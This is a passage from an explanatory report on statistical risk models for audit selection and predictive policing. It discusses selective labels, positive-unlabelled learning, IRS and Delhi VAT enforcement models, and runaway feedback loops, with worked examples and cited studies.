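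The adjustment affects who appears responsible for the gap. The IRS's *Distribution of Tax Year 2014-2015 Individual Income Tax and Self-Employment Tax Underreporting* (2024) attributes 21% of the underreporting gap to taxpayers with true incomes below $50,000. Without the adjustment, their share would be 29%. If the IRS sorted taxpayers by reported income, the share would be 45%, because people who hide income look poorer on their returns than they are. Any risk model that uses declared income has the same problem, because it places some evaders in the wrong income group before anyone audits them.

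### Evasion at the top that random audits miss

At very high incomes, even the best examiners may miss most of the evasion. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, studied 105,167 random audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. Examiners found that taxpayers across most of the income distribution had left out 4% to 5% of their true income, compared with 0.6% for the top 0.01%. If these findings are taken at face value, the richest taxpayers were the most honest, and a risk model trained on these audits would score them as low-risk.

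The IRS's operational audits found far more evasion among the top 0.01% than the random audits implied. Between 2007 and 2013, the IRS audited about 17% of this group each year, and examiners recommended $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone who wasn't audited had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed, compared with less than 0.05% in the random audits. Both figures use examiners' recommendations before any appeal. Appeals may have reduced the $967 million, but they would have had to eliminate about 96% of it to bring the two figures into line.

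Offshore accounts explain part of the difference. After the US government began pressuring foreign banks in 2008, thousands of Americans disclosed accounts they had hidden. Guyton and colleagues found 41 people who first reported a tax-haven account after a random audit that had covered foreign accounts. Examiners had flagged fewer than five of them. The sample is small and itself selected, because anyone a random audit had caught would have had no hidden account left to disclose. The researchers therefore also checked the full random sample, where examiners had found hidden accounts far less often than the disclosures implied. Close to 7% of the top 0.01% were on the researchers' lists of people who had disclosed accounts.

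Private businesses account for the larger part of these missed violations. Partnerships and S corporations, a type of US company, pay no tax on their profits, and the owners report those profits on their own tax returns. Examiners in the random audits usually checked the owner's return but not the company's. They found that sole proprietors had left out 37% of their business income, but owners of these companies only 5%. When the IRS randomly audited the returns of 4,515 S corporations for 2003 and 2004, it found that they had underreported 19.5% of their net income.

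Detection-controlled estimation cannot estimate the evasion hidden in offshore accounts and companies, because hardly any examiner found the accounts and the decision to examine a company's books depended mostly on procedure. Guyton and colleagues still use the method for evasion that a good examiner could have found. They also suggest that the evasion hardest to detect is concentrated among people with the highest incomes because a shell company or trust costs much the same for any buyer, so hiding income this way is worthwhile only for people with a lot of it.

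The amount of evasion the audits missed is far less certain. In the random audits, the top 1% account for 11.4% of unreported income. After adding estimates of offshore and business evasion, Guyton and colleagues put the share at 20.7%, 33.0% or 44.2%, depending on assumptions such as the total wealth held offshore and how evasion by company owners varies with income. Later reports from foreign banks support some of the assumptions in the middle scenario. In those reports, the top 0.01% held about 33% of the offshore wealth, close to the scenario's 36%.

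The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter assume that the top 1% has a steady share of unreported income, about 18%, and argue that audit data support this. Guyton and colleagues answer that those data leave out the evasion in dispute. Their own estimates of that share, which now include detection-controlled adjustments, run from 21.9% to 39.4%. But they concede that nobody knows how to distribute the adjustment by income, and that the choice moves the estimated evasion rate in the top 0.1% by about 10 percentage points. The IRS's own estimate of the misreporting rate drops above $1 million of true income, and the agency lists poor detection, legal tax avoidance and more honest reporting as possible reasons.

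## Using the cases that were never audited

In the 10,000-return example, the office did not audit 9,600 of the returns. It has no outcomes for them, but it has everything the taxpayers declared. An analyst can count these returns as compliant, treat their status as unknown, or ignore outcomes and look for unusual returns.

### Counting unaudited cases as compliant

The simplest treatment is to enter a zero for every case without a confirmed violation. This produces a complete table that any standard method can handle, and most of the zeros are correct, because 8,670 of the 9,600 unaudited returns comply. But 930 of the 1,040 violators are then labeled compliant in the training data. Lenders have a similar gap for applicants they turned down, and they call filling it reject inference.

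A model trained on this table estimates a violation rate of 82/8,000 = 1.0% for type A and 28/2,000 = 1.4% for type B, about a tenth of the true 9.5% and 14%. The two types are in the right order, but only by luck. Let s be 1 for a case with a confirmed violation on file and 0 for every other case, audited or not. Then

P(s = 1 | x) = e(x) m1(x) d(x),

which is the audit probability times the violation rate among audited cases times the detection rate. A low value can mean that these taxpayers seldom break the rules, that the office seldom audits them, or that its examiners miss a lot.

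Suppose a staff shortage halves the audits of type B from 200 to 100. Examiners would find about 14 violations, and type B's estimated rate would fall to 0.7%, below type A's, although no taxpayer's behavior had changed. A model trained on such a table learns where audits happen, so if one region has twice as many examiners per taxpayer as another, the model will predict more evasion in the first region.

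Training on the audited returns alone avoids this error, since type B's hit rate stays at 14% whether the office audits 100 or 200 returns at random. That model is wrong only about type A, where examiners used the warning sign to choose returns. Counting unaudited cases as compliant makes the estimates depend on how many cases examiners choose as well as how they choose them.

### Treating unaudited cases as unlabelled

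In many enforcement records, some cases are confirmed violations and the status of every other case is unknown. Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for such data. Its best-known result, from Elkan and Noto's *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008), can be derived in two steps.

If examiners never record a violation against a compliant taxpayer, s can be 1 only when Y* is 1. The chance of a confirmed violation is therefore the chance of a violation times the chance that the office confirms it:

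P(s = 1 | x) = P(Y* = 1 | x) × c(x), where c(x) = P(s = 1 | Y* = 1, x).

Call c(x) the catch rate. It is the share of all violators with characteristics x whose violations the office has confirmed. The detection rate is higher, because it leaves out violators who never had an audit. If the catch rate is the same number c for every kind of case, dividing both sides by it gives

P(Y* = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | x) / c.

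If every violator has the same probability c of being caught, a model that counts unaudited cases as compliant underestimates the probability of violation by the same factor everywhere, and dividing its estimates by c corrects them. Elkan and Noto assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of all positive cases, which makes c constant. For a tax office, this means that the violators it has caught are a random sample of all violators.

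The example nearly satisfies the condition. The office has caught 82 of the 760 violators in type A, or 10.8%, and 28 of the 280 in type B, or 10%. The overall catch rate is 110/1,040 = 10.6%, and dividing by it gives estimates close to the truth. After the staff shortage, the overall catch rate is 96/1,040 = 9.2%, and the method fails:

| Audits of type B | Type | Recorded as violators | Catch rate | Estimate after division | True rate |
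|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | A | 1.0% | 10.8% | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| 200 | B | 1.4% | 10% | 13.2% | 14% |
| 100 | A | 1.0% | 10.8% | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | B | 0.7% | 5% | 7.6% | 14% |

The two catch rates were similar at first only because two differences happened to cancel. The office audited type B returns four times as often as type A, but its type A audits were about 4.3 times as likely to find a violator as random audits would have been. Missed violations would make the catch rates differ, as the staff shortage does. If examiners found only half of type B's violations, its catch rate would again be 5%.

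Dividing by a constant also leaves the order of the cases unchanged. An office that only wants to know whom to audit first therefore gets the same list, with the same mistakes, as if it had counted every unaudited case as compliant.

The catch rate cannot be calculated from the file because the number of violators is unknown. A common shortcut estimates it as the average recorded share among confirmed violators. This works only if every violator belongs to a type of case that always breaks the rules, because the recorded share for that type then equals the catch rate, c. Neither type in the example always breaks the rules, and the shortcut gives a catch rate of 1.1% and an impossible violation rate of 125% for type B. Random audits are a better source. The 200 random audits of type B found violations in 14% of cases, which implies 280 violators and a catch rate of 10%. Applying that catch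 rate to type A gives a violation rate of 10.3%, but this assumes that both types have the same catch rate. After the staff shortage, the same calculation would give type A a violation rate of about 20%.

Researchers in this field doubt that a constant catch rate is common. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) write that most data of this kind is subject to selection bias, since the labelled cases may be easier to obtain or more obvious. A weaker assumption lets the catch rate vary with recorded characteristics. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) derives this assumption from the missing-at-random condition. If the office knew the catch rate for each type, it could divide the number of caught cases by 10.8% in type A and by 5% in type B, and both estimates would be exactly right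 even after the staff shortage.

Catch rates are hard to find out. An analyst who assumes that outcomes are missing at random, and that audits find everything, would use the audit probability as the catch rate. In type A this means dividing 1.025% by 2.5%, which gives the same misleading hit rate of 41%. This version therefore also fails under hidden selection, unless someone can measure the catch rate another way. Bekker and colleagues also propose a method for situations where nobody fully understands how the labels arose. It needs further assumptions, but in their experiments it produced better classifiers than ignoring the selection did.

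Agreement between models doesn't show what share of evaders they catch. *Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* (2021) describes a neural network and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on evaders that the authorities had already identified. The network flagged 149,921 taxpayers and the forest 128,227. The researchers considered the 43,650 on both lists more likely to be evaders because two methods had picked them independently. They acknowledged that the training data tied both methods to the authorities' assumptions about evaders. Both models would therefore miss any kind of evader that the authorities had never looked for.

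Positive-unlabelled learning also discards information if an agency records its clean audits. In the example, the method would treat the 290 returns with clean audits like the 9,600 that nobody checked. This loses less information where examiners miss many violations, because a clean audit is then weak evidence of compliance. The method is best suited to agencies that record only the violations they find.

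### Shell firms in Delhi

Delhi's tax department kept records of this kind. Under a value added tax (VAT), each firm pays tax on its sales minus its purchases. A shell firm exists only on paper and issues invoices for goods it never supplied, so that a genuine firm can claim purchases it never made. In an example from research on the problem, a supplier with $60 of sales buys fake invoices for $41 of inputs and pays tax on $19. The shell firm claims $40 of purchases, pays tax on $1 and splits the gain with its customer. According to media reports, Delhi lost about $300 million a year this way.

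Delhi tax officials listed risky firms by a few signs, such as high turnover, little tax paid relative to turnover, or an invalid address, and sent inspectors to visit them. The department cancelled the registration of firms that failed the inspection. Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2019) explain in *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* that the department recorded only the cancelled firms and kept no organised record of which firms it had inspected, when or why. Nobody could therefore calculate an audit probability or a hit rate from these records.

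The researchers first trained a random forest to separate the cancelled firms from all the others, which amounts to counting the others as legitimate. They scored each firm with a model trained on different firms, so that the zero entered for an uncaught firm could not pull down its own score. Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2018), in *Who is Bogus?*, a presentation of the work, show how many known shell firms the model ranked near the top:

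| Rank by score | Firms | Known shell firms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 400 | 400 | 305 | 76% |
| 401 to 800 | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| 801 to 1,200 | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| 1,201 to 2,500 | 1,300 | 29 | 2% |
| All others | 313,229 | 132 | 0.04% |

The 76% is a minimum, because some of the other 95 firms in the top group may be undetected shell firms. But the department had already cancelled the 305, so its next inspections would go to firms like the remaining 95, and the table does not show how many of those are shells.

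For a more realistic test, the researchers rolled the data back to an earlier date, labelled as shell firms only those the department had cancelled by then, and retrained the model. They then counted how many of the 400 highest-scoring firms the department cancelled later. For three of the six dates they tried, the count was about 155 firms, or 39%. For the latest date it was 10, but the department cancelled only 22 firms in the whole sample after that date, so the low count mostly reflects the short time left for cancellations. *Who's bogus?* (2018), the published paper, estimated from this simulation that acting on the model's recommendations could have recovered US$40 million.

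The roll-back shows that the model could have found shell firms earlier than officials did. It cannot show whether the model would find the kinds officials never caught, because a shell firm counts as a success only if the department eventually cancelled it. There is some evidence that the model did more than copy the officials' list. Officials looked for firms that paid little tax relative to turnover, but the known shell firms tended to have ratios in the middle of the range. The researchers took this as a sign that shell firms knew which values would attract attention.

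### The field trial

Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) ran a field trial in an Indian state, described in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* They trained a model on several years of tax returns, had inspectors visit the firms it marked as suspicious, and left a randomly selected group of firms uninspected. The model accurately identified non-existent firms in simulations and in the field, but the inspections did not significantly increase the number of cancelled registrations or the amount of tax recovered.

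An accurate model can have little effect if the department would have cancelled most of the fake firms it flags anyway. Suppose inspectors visit 100 flagged firms, find that 60 don't exist, and the department cancels those 60. If it would have cancelled 55 of the 100 without inspections, perhaps because the firms stopped filing or officials already suspected them, the inspections added only 5 cancellations. The hit rate is 60%, but the effect is 5 percentage points. The 55 can be estimated only from the withheld group, the flagged firms that were not inspected.

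Barwahwala and colleagues give two reasons for the gap, based on how the tax department worked. The first is selection bias. A model trained on past cancellations learns what caught firms look like, so it tends to flag firms that the department's ordinary methods would also reach. The test data come from the same process, so good test results do not reveal the problem. The second is the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing systems. An inspector's visit does not by itself cancel a registration or collect tax. In 2018 the researchers had already warned that inspectors would need reasons for a visit that a complex model does not readily supply, and that it would be hard to recover money from a shell firm's trading partners.

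The trial is stronger evidence than the Delhi simulation because it has a randomly chosen comparison group. Its result was not statistically significant, but that does not rule out a modest benefit, and the trial tested one department's procedures as well as one model. It does suggest that the simulation's US$40 million forecast was too optimistic, since the simulation assumed that the department would act on every recommendation and recover the money.

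### Scoring how unusual a return is

An agency can avoid labels altogether by looking for anomalies, meaning returns that do not fit the pattern of other returns. The IRS has built several models of this kind. They estimate what each line of a return should contain, given the other lines, and compare the estimate with what the taxpayer wrote. In the notation of Vossler, Goldin and Ho, in *Using Anomaly Scores from Unlabeled Data to Improve Supervised Risk Estimation*, the anomaly score for line j is

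x_j − g_j(x_−j),

where x_j is the reported amount, x_−j stands for all the other lines, and g_j is a model that predicts line j from them. Suppose a plumber claims $30,000 in vehicle costs, and plumbers with similar sales, wages and materials usually claim $9,000. The score for that line is $21,000. Training g_j needs only filed returns, which the IRS has in the millions.

This differs from looking for returns that are far from all others. A person with a very large income files a return unlike almost anyone else's, but that alone doesn't show whether the person complied. Vossler and colleagues found that scores based on the relationships between lines worked better for tax audits than scores based on distance from other returns.

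The IRS uses the idea at two stages of audit selection for individual returns. The inspector general's report *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (TIGTA, May 2025) describes a classification model that picks the three most suspicious issues on returns already chosen by the older score. It replaced manual classification of those returns, although the IRS manual still sets out the human procedure. The IRS runs the model about six times per tax year as more returns come in, and examiners can drop its suggestions or add their own. A second model, for choosing returns to audit, adds the line scores into one score for the whole return. It assumes that evaders understate income and overstate expenses, so the direction of a gap matters as well as its size.

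Two other models cover businesses. The Line Anomaly Recommender scores corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million, and the IRS began using it in March 2021. The other looks for outliers among large partnerships, of which the IRS counted 1,617 for tax year 2021. Staff review the output of both models before anyone opens an audit.

### Why the IRS left out past audit results

Part of the reason is timing. The IRS could open the first audits of tax year 2021 returns in October 2022, and the classification model finished its last run for that year in February 2023, so few audits had ended by then. Corporate audits take longer, and those that closed in fiscal 2023 had taken more than a year on average. Partnership audits are so rare that they provide little data to learn from, with Vossler and colleagues citing an audit rate of 0.05% for 2019.

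The IRS also had reasons to look beyond its audit records. Its older model for corporations learned from past results, and nearly half of the audits it led to between fiscal 2015 and 2018 ended without any change. Managers of the partnership programme wanted a model that could keep up with taxpayers' changing behaviour. To reduce bias, the IRS trains its current corporate model on every return in the relevant class. This removes one source of bias, because the model does not learn from examiners' past choices.

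The IRS replaces that bias with an assumption that unusual returns are more likely to be wrong. A taxpayer with a good reason for an odd expense will score high, and a common violation can look normal. According to Vossler and colleagues, the IRS estimates that 76% of sole proprietors misreported their total business expenses in 2013 to 2015. If most plumbers overstate their vehicle costs, the model's expected amount is too high, and a plumber who overstates them by the usual amount gets a low score. Someone who hides cash sales along with the matching purchases may also file a consistent return.

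*Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study by González and Valásquez of 582,161 firms in Chile, of which only 1,692 had a label showing whether they had committed fraud. The researchers grouped the firms by behaviour without using the labels. The groups had some recognisable patterns but did not appear useful for finding false invoices.

### What the inspector general found

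TIGTA could find little evidence on whether the IRS's models selected better audits. In a pilot, the model for selecting individual returns led to more assessed tax per hour of examination, but a larger share of audits ended with no change. The IRS had not decided whether to use the model.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose 100 audits chosen the old way find errors in 80 returns, worth $5,000 each, and 100 audits chosen by the new model find errors in 60, worth $10,000 each. If both sets take the same hours, the new model brings in 50% more tax but doubles the number of audits that find no errors. IRS management told TIGTA that these "no-change" audits tend to close sooner, so a model that produces more of them may also use fewer hours, which would raise its tax per hour. The IRS commissioner had told Congress in February 2024 that AI could reduce no-change audits, but the pilot did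 worse on that measure.

The IRS had no results to compare for the business models. It had no data on how audits chosen by the Line Anomaly Recommender had turned out, and the first 82 partnership audits, of firms averaging more than $10 billion in assets, were still open. The classification model had better support, because the IRS had tested it against manual classification in a controlled trial. But management's estimate that the classification model would bring in $26.1 million a year came from moving 14 human classifiers to audit work, so it does not measure whether the model picks better issues.

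The IRS tested the corporate model on past audits before using it, but did not run a randomised trial. Testing on past audits brings back the selection bias that the model was meant to avoid. It shows how the model ranks returns that earlier methods chose, but there are no outcomes for the unusual returns those methods passed over. Future audit results will also be hard to interpret, because the IRS uses the model to choose cases for newly hired examiners. If an audit finds no errors, the return may have been correct or the examiner may have missed something.

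An agency can therefore train an anomaly model without audit results, but it needs them to test the model. The gap between a reported and an expected amount is measured in dollars, but it is not an estimate of the tax owed, and unaudited returns cannot show how often a large gap is a violation. To learn that, the agency has to audit some high-scoring returns. It also has to check some low-scoring ones to learn what the model misses. The IRS told TIGTA that it was reviewing a sample of partnership returns that the model had rated as having no risk. It also agreed to set up a plan for measuring the models' performance, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

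Vossler and colleagues tested anomaly scores this way. They used 35,456 returns with business income from the IRS's random audits for tax years 2009 to 2014, along with about 1.3 million unaudited returns. They trained the line-by-line models on the unaudited returns, calculated each audited return's anomaly scores, and added these as inputs to a second model that predicted the audit adjustment. They then compared this model with one trained on the audited returns alone, assuming that the IRS could audit 1.5% of returns.

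The anomaly scores raised the underreporting found per audit by 8% on average across business expense categories, and by 3.48% in the categories with the highest risk of misreporting. Because the IRS had chosen the audits at random, the researchers had an outcome for every return that either model might have selected. The gain grew with the number of unaudited returns and shrank as the number of audited ones rose, so unaudited returns are most useful to an agency that has few random audits.

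## Risk models that choose their own next training data

An agency that uses a risk model usually audits the cases with the highest scores, then retrains the model with the results added to its data. This creates what researchers call a feedback loop, in which the scores determine which outcomes the agency learns and those outcomes determine the next scores. After a few rounds, most of the training data comes from cases selected using the model's earlier scores rather than by examiners' habits.

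### The loop in the 10,000-return example

Suppose the office trains a model on its 400 audits and then follows it strictly. The model uses only the type of return, so it scores every type A return at 41% and every type B return at 14%. The office spends all 400 of the next year's audits on type A and picks the returns at random, because their scores are identical. Assume that each year brings 10,000 new returns with the same mix and that nobody's behaviour changes. On average, 400 random audits of type A find 38 violations. The office adds these to its earlier results and recalculates the hit rate:

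| After | Audits of A so far | Violations found | A's record | B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 82 | 41% | 14% |
| Year 1 | 600 | 120 | 20% | 14% |
| Year 2 | 1,000 | 158 | 15.8% | 14% |
| Year 3 | 1,400 | 196 | 14.0% | 14% |
| Year 4 | 1,800 | 234 | 13.0% | 14% |

Type A's recorded violation rate takes four years to drop below type B's. In each of those years the office finds 38 violations, 18 fewer than the 56 that 400 random audits of type B would have found. The correction is slow because the record still includes the old audits. If the office had used only the latest round of audits for each type, it would have seen type A's true rate of 9.5% after one year. The correction also depends on the office choosing type A returns at random instead of by the warning sign.

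Now suppose that type B's record starts at 7%, because examiners missed half of its violations in the first round. Type A's record falls towards 9.5% but, on average, never below it, so the office never audits type B again. It never discovers the error and keeps losing 18 violations a year.

Bad luck can do the same damage even if examiners miss nothing. The first 200 random audits of type B would find 28 violations on average, but about 2% of the time they would find 18 or fewer, which would put type B's record below type A's true rate. With 50 audits instead of 200, the chance of such a low record is about 15%. A smaller error can also last a long time. If type B's record stood at 10%, type A's record would take 32 years to fall below it.

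When an agency audits the cases its model scores as high-risk, it finds overestimates, which the model can then learn to correct, but misses most underestimates. The errors that remain in the scores are therefore mostly underestimates, and the agency can find them only by auditing some cases that the model rates as safe.

Mathematicians study the same trap in "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, where a player learns only about the machine they play. A greedy rule always plays the machine with the best record so far. A proof in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) relies on the fact that a neglected machine's record never changes. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the classic case, in which a player tries two machines once each. If the better one loses and the worse one wins, the greedy player never returns to the better one. More trials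 at the start make this less likely but do not rule it out. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of problems, a greedy rule has a fixed chance of getting permanently stuck on an inferior option.

### An urn model of runaway feedback

The best-known mathematical account of the loop is *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017). Predictive policing programs use past crime records to forecast where crimes will happen, and police departments send patrols there. In the paper's model, one officer covers two districts, north and south. An urn holds red balls for the north and black balls for the south. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. A patrol discovers an incident with probability λN in the north and λS in the south, and after each discovery the officer adds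 a ball of that district's colour. The urn represents the crime record, and each district's share of the balls is its chance of being patrolled next.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, the officer can never learn this from the record. The long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 red and 20 black balls at the start, the officer will make about three quarters of all patrols in the north forever, even though the crime rates are equal.

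If the rates differ, let x be the share of red balls. On a day when the officer adds a ball, the chance that it is red is

xλN / (xλN + (1 − x)λS).

This is larger than x whenever λN > λS, so the red share tends to rise from any starting point. Its average drift is proportional to (λN − λS)x(1 − x), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. A theorem about urns shows that the share settles at whichever of these points it drifts towards. With rates of 11% in the north and 10% in the south, the officer ends up patrolling only the north, although the south has almost half the crime.

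That limit can take extremely long to reach. The number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls to the power λN/λS, which is 1.1 here. If the two counts start equal, the officer would have to log billions of incidents before 90% of patrols went north. Runaway concentration of patrols is a practical danger where crime rates differ a lot or the starting record is lopsided.

The result is also a failure only because Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each district's share of crime. A tax office that wants to find as many violations as possible would be right to concentrate on the type with the higher rate. The more general problem is that the urn counts incidents without dividing by the number of patrols. This is the same mistake as counting every unaudited return as compliant. Using hit rates, as in the 10,000-return example, avoids it.

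To correct the bias, the officer draws a second ball after discovering an incident and logs the incident only if the two colours differ. The daily chance of logging a northern incident becomes xλN(1 − x), and that of logging a southern incident becomes (1 − x)λSx. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so the officer adds red and black balls in the ratio λN to λS. An officer who spends 90% of patrols in the north discards 90% of the incidents found there and 10% of those found in the south. Survey statisticians get the same result by weighting each observation by the inverse of its chance of selection.

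Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. In one comparison, the busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of patrols. Its share rose to 100% without the correction but settled near 56.7% with it. Residents also report crimes that no patrol discovered, which weakens the feedback loop. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the researchers' formula gives the busier district about 60% of patrols, slightly more than it should receive.

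The correction works because the officer chooses districts at random, with a known chance of visiting each. An office that always audits the top-scoring type never audits the other, so reweighting could not correct type B's score if it were stuck at 7%. The correction also assumes that patrols discover crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues say it might fail otherwise.

### The Oakland simulation and its critics

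The Oakland estimates came from a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which Isaac (2018) describes in detail in *Human in the Loop*. They modeled what would happen if the city used the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing program, to look for drug crime. To measure drug use independently of the police, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city. Estimated drug use was spread across Oakland, but police records of drug crime were concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, two mostly non-white and low-income areas.

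The algorithm, trained on the police records, would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. This result involves no feedback loop, since the algorithm only reproduced the pattern in its data. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers had a 20% chance each day of discovering additional crimes in the places they targeted. The algorithm then rated those places as increasingly risky relative to the rest of the city. The simulation shows how the algorithm reacts to extra discoveries, but not how many extra crimes real patrols would discover, because the researchers chose the 20% figure.

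Critics made three main objections, and Lum answered them in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group:

- PredPol learns from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied that the Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest, and that residents of some areas report less crime than others.
- People do not always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not show where drug crime happens. Lum cited research that most drug use happens indoors and noted that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession.
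- PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys offered an independent comparison, and Isaac points to emails from 2012 and 2013 in which the company's lobbyist listed drug crimes among those it could predict.

The reply about victim reports is persuasive about bias but less persuasive about the feedback loop. A victim can report a burglary whether or not a patrol was nearby, so reports can be biased without the bias growing each time the model is retrained.

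Later simulations suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the city and the data. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 days of real crime records from Baltimore, assuming that victims reported 40% of crimes and that patrols discovered others. The feedback loop appeared both with PredPol's algorithm and with the hot-spot maps that police used long before it. On average, PredPol's algorithm was fairer and more accurate than the maps. In some runs, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods. The simulation took past crimes as given, so patrols could discover crimes but not deter them.

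### What happened when police used the forecasts

Field evidence on arrests is more reassuring, but it mostly concerns crimes that victims report. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers were randomly given either the algorithm's or a human analyst's map of 20 small areas to patrol. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's days. Arrests inside the mapped areas were about twice as high on the algorithm's days, but so was recorded crime, and arrests per crime were the same or lower.

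The trial does not rule out a feedback loop. It compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had the same biases, and the algorithm learned from reports of burglary and car crime, not from arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses arrests or discretionary offences as inputs. R Street's *What Works in American Policing* also notes that several researchers who wrote an earlier paper on the Los Angeles trial had a financial stake in PredPol, which is a conflict of interest.

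*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied patrols in a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the program's inputs, which changed which areas it assigned to officers. The program kept calculating the old areas in the background, so Jabri could compare places of similar risk with and without extra patrols. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 areas, but recorded traffic incidents appeared to rise. Racial disparities in arrests for traffic incidents and serious violent crime grew.

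These results suggest two opposite feedback loops. Patrols deter crimes that victims report, so the next forecast for that area falls. But patrols raise the next forecast for offences that are recorded mainly because an officer saw them. Tax evasion belongs with the second kind because hardly any of it is recorded without an audit, so the Los Angeles result gives a tax office little reassurance.

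### When people react to the audits

Patrols also change the crime rates that a model is trained to predict. In a year-long experiment in Pittsburgh, predicted hot spots that received extra patrols had 25.3% less serious violent crime than those that did not (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*). A model trained on the results would rate the patrolled places as safer, although they might be safer only while the patrols continue.

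Taxpayers also react to audits. An audited person may expect more audits and declare more, or may assume that the tax office won't be back soon and declare less, which economists call the bomb-crater effect. In *Predicting the Deterrence Effect of Tax Audits*, Rabasco and Battiston (2023) studied 2,935 self-employed Italians and sole proprietors audited in 2010. Their declared income fell by €205 on average the next year, but a machine-learning model identified a group whose declarations rose by €14,461 on average. The audits were not random, so part of the difference may reflect who got audited, although Rabasco and Battiston argue that it is causal.

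Such reactions can strengthen the loop or break it. Suppose constant audits halved type A's violation rate to 4.75%. After eight years, its recorded rate would fall below the mistaken 7% estimate for type B. The office would then return to auditing type B and find the old error, but only because taxpayers' behaviour had changed.

In machine learning, performative prediction means that using a model changes the population it describes. The aim is often a stable model, one that remains the best fit for the population after people have reacted to it. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if people react weakly enough. The condition is εβ/γ < 1, where ε measures how strongly the population shifts when the model changes, β how sensitive the training is to changes in the data, and γ how sharply curved the training error is around its minimum. The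 result assumes that the agency sees everyone's outcome after each round.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, drop that assumption. Their lender scores every applicant but learns whether an applicant repays only if the score is above a cutoff. An office that audits every return scored above a cutoff is in the same position. They prove that retraining only on the observed outcomes can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even if nobody reacts to the model.

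The proof uses a small example. Every case has the outcome, and a feature x equals 1 for 10% of cases and −1 for the rest. The model has a single weight θ between 0 and some maximum B, and it predicts the outcome with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). If the agency saw all the outcomes, the best weight would be 0. But under any positive weight, only cases with x = 1 pass the cutoff. All of them have the outcome, so retraining on them pushes the weight up to B, where it stays. The example is extreme because the model has no constant term, so it cannot represent a population in which everyone has the outcome. It proves only that such failures are possible.

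Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on real outcomes where they exist and on a worst case elsewhere. For each unseen case, the agency must supply the lowest and highest plausible probabilities of the outcome. If η = εβ/γ is below 1, the model ends up within κ/(1 − η) of the stable one, where κ is the largest gap that the missing outcomes can cause in one round of retraining. κ shrinks when fewer cases are unseen or the plausible range is narrower.

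The range comes from assuming that similar cases have similar probabilities. If an office's recorded rate for type A has settled near 9.5%, and the office assumes that type B's rate differs by at most 6 points, it would put type B's rate between 3.5% and 15.5%. That range includes the true rate of 14% and shows that type B's rate could be higher than type A's.

In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closer to the stable model than the four alternatives tested. Reusing data from earlier rounds did almost no better than training on the latest accepted applicants, because the lender had still never seen the outcomes of people it always rejected. The simulation was easier than an audit office's situation because every visible outcome was correct and the cutoff depended only on recorded data, which ruled out hidden selection. The researchers gave the method the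 true limit on how much similar cases can differ, which a lender cannot learn from the applicants above its cutoff. When they estimated the limit instead, they used a small group of applicants accepted at random.

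## Accuracy and group differences measured on audited cases

An agency that uses a risk model to choose whom to audit needs to know what share of violators the audits catch, how often they burden honest people, and whether they fall fairly on different groups. It usually tries to answer these questions from its own audit records, which cover only the cases that an examiner or an earlier model picked.

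### What hit rates leave out

The 400 audits in the 10,000-return example divide the returns into four groups:

| | Break the rules | Comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 110 | 290 | 400 |
| Not audited | 930 | 8,670 | 9,600 |

If its examiners miss nothing, the office can fill in the first row from its file, but it knows only the total for the second. It can calculate the hit rate, 110/400 = 27.5%, and the no-change rate, 72.5%, from the first row. The catch rate, the share of all violators that the office caught, is 10.6%, but calculating it requires the number of violators among unaudited returns, 930, which the office doesn't know. From its file, the office can tell only that the catch rate is between 1.1%, if every unaudited return broke the rules, and 100%, if none did.

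The false-positive rate is the share of compliant taxpayers whom the office audits, here 290/8,960 = 3.2%. People easily confuse it with the no-change rate, which divides the same 290 by the number of audits and is 72.5% here. When violations are rare, an office can approximate the false-positive rate by treating everyone as compliant, which gives 290/10,000 = 2.9%. This approximation does not work for the share of violators caught.

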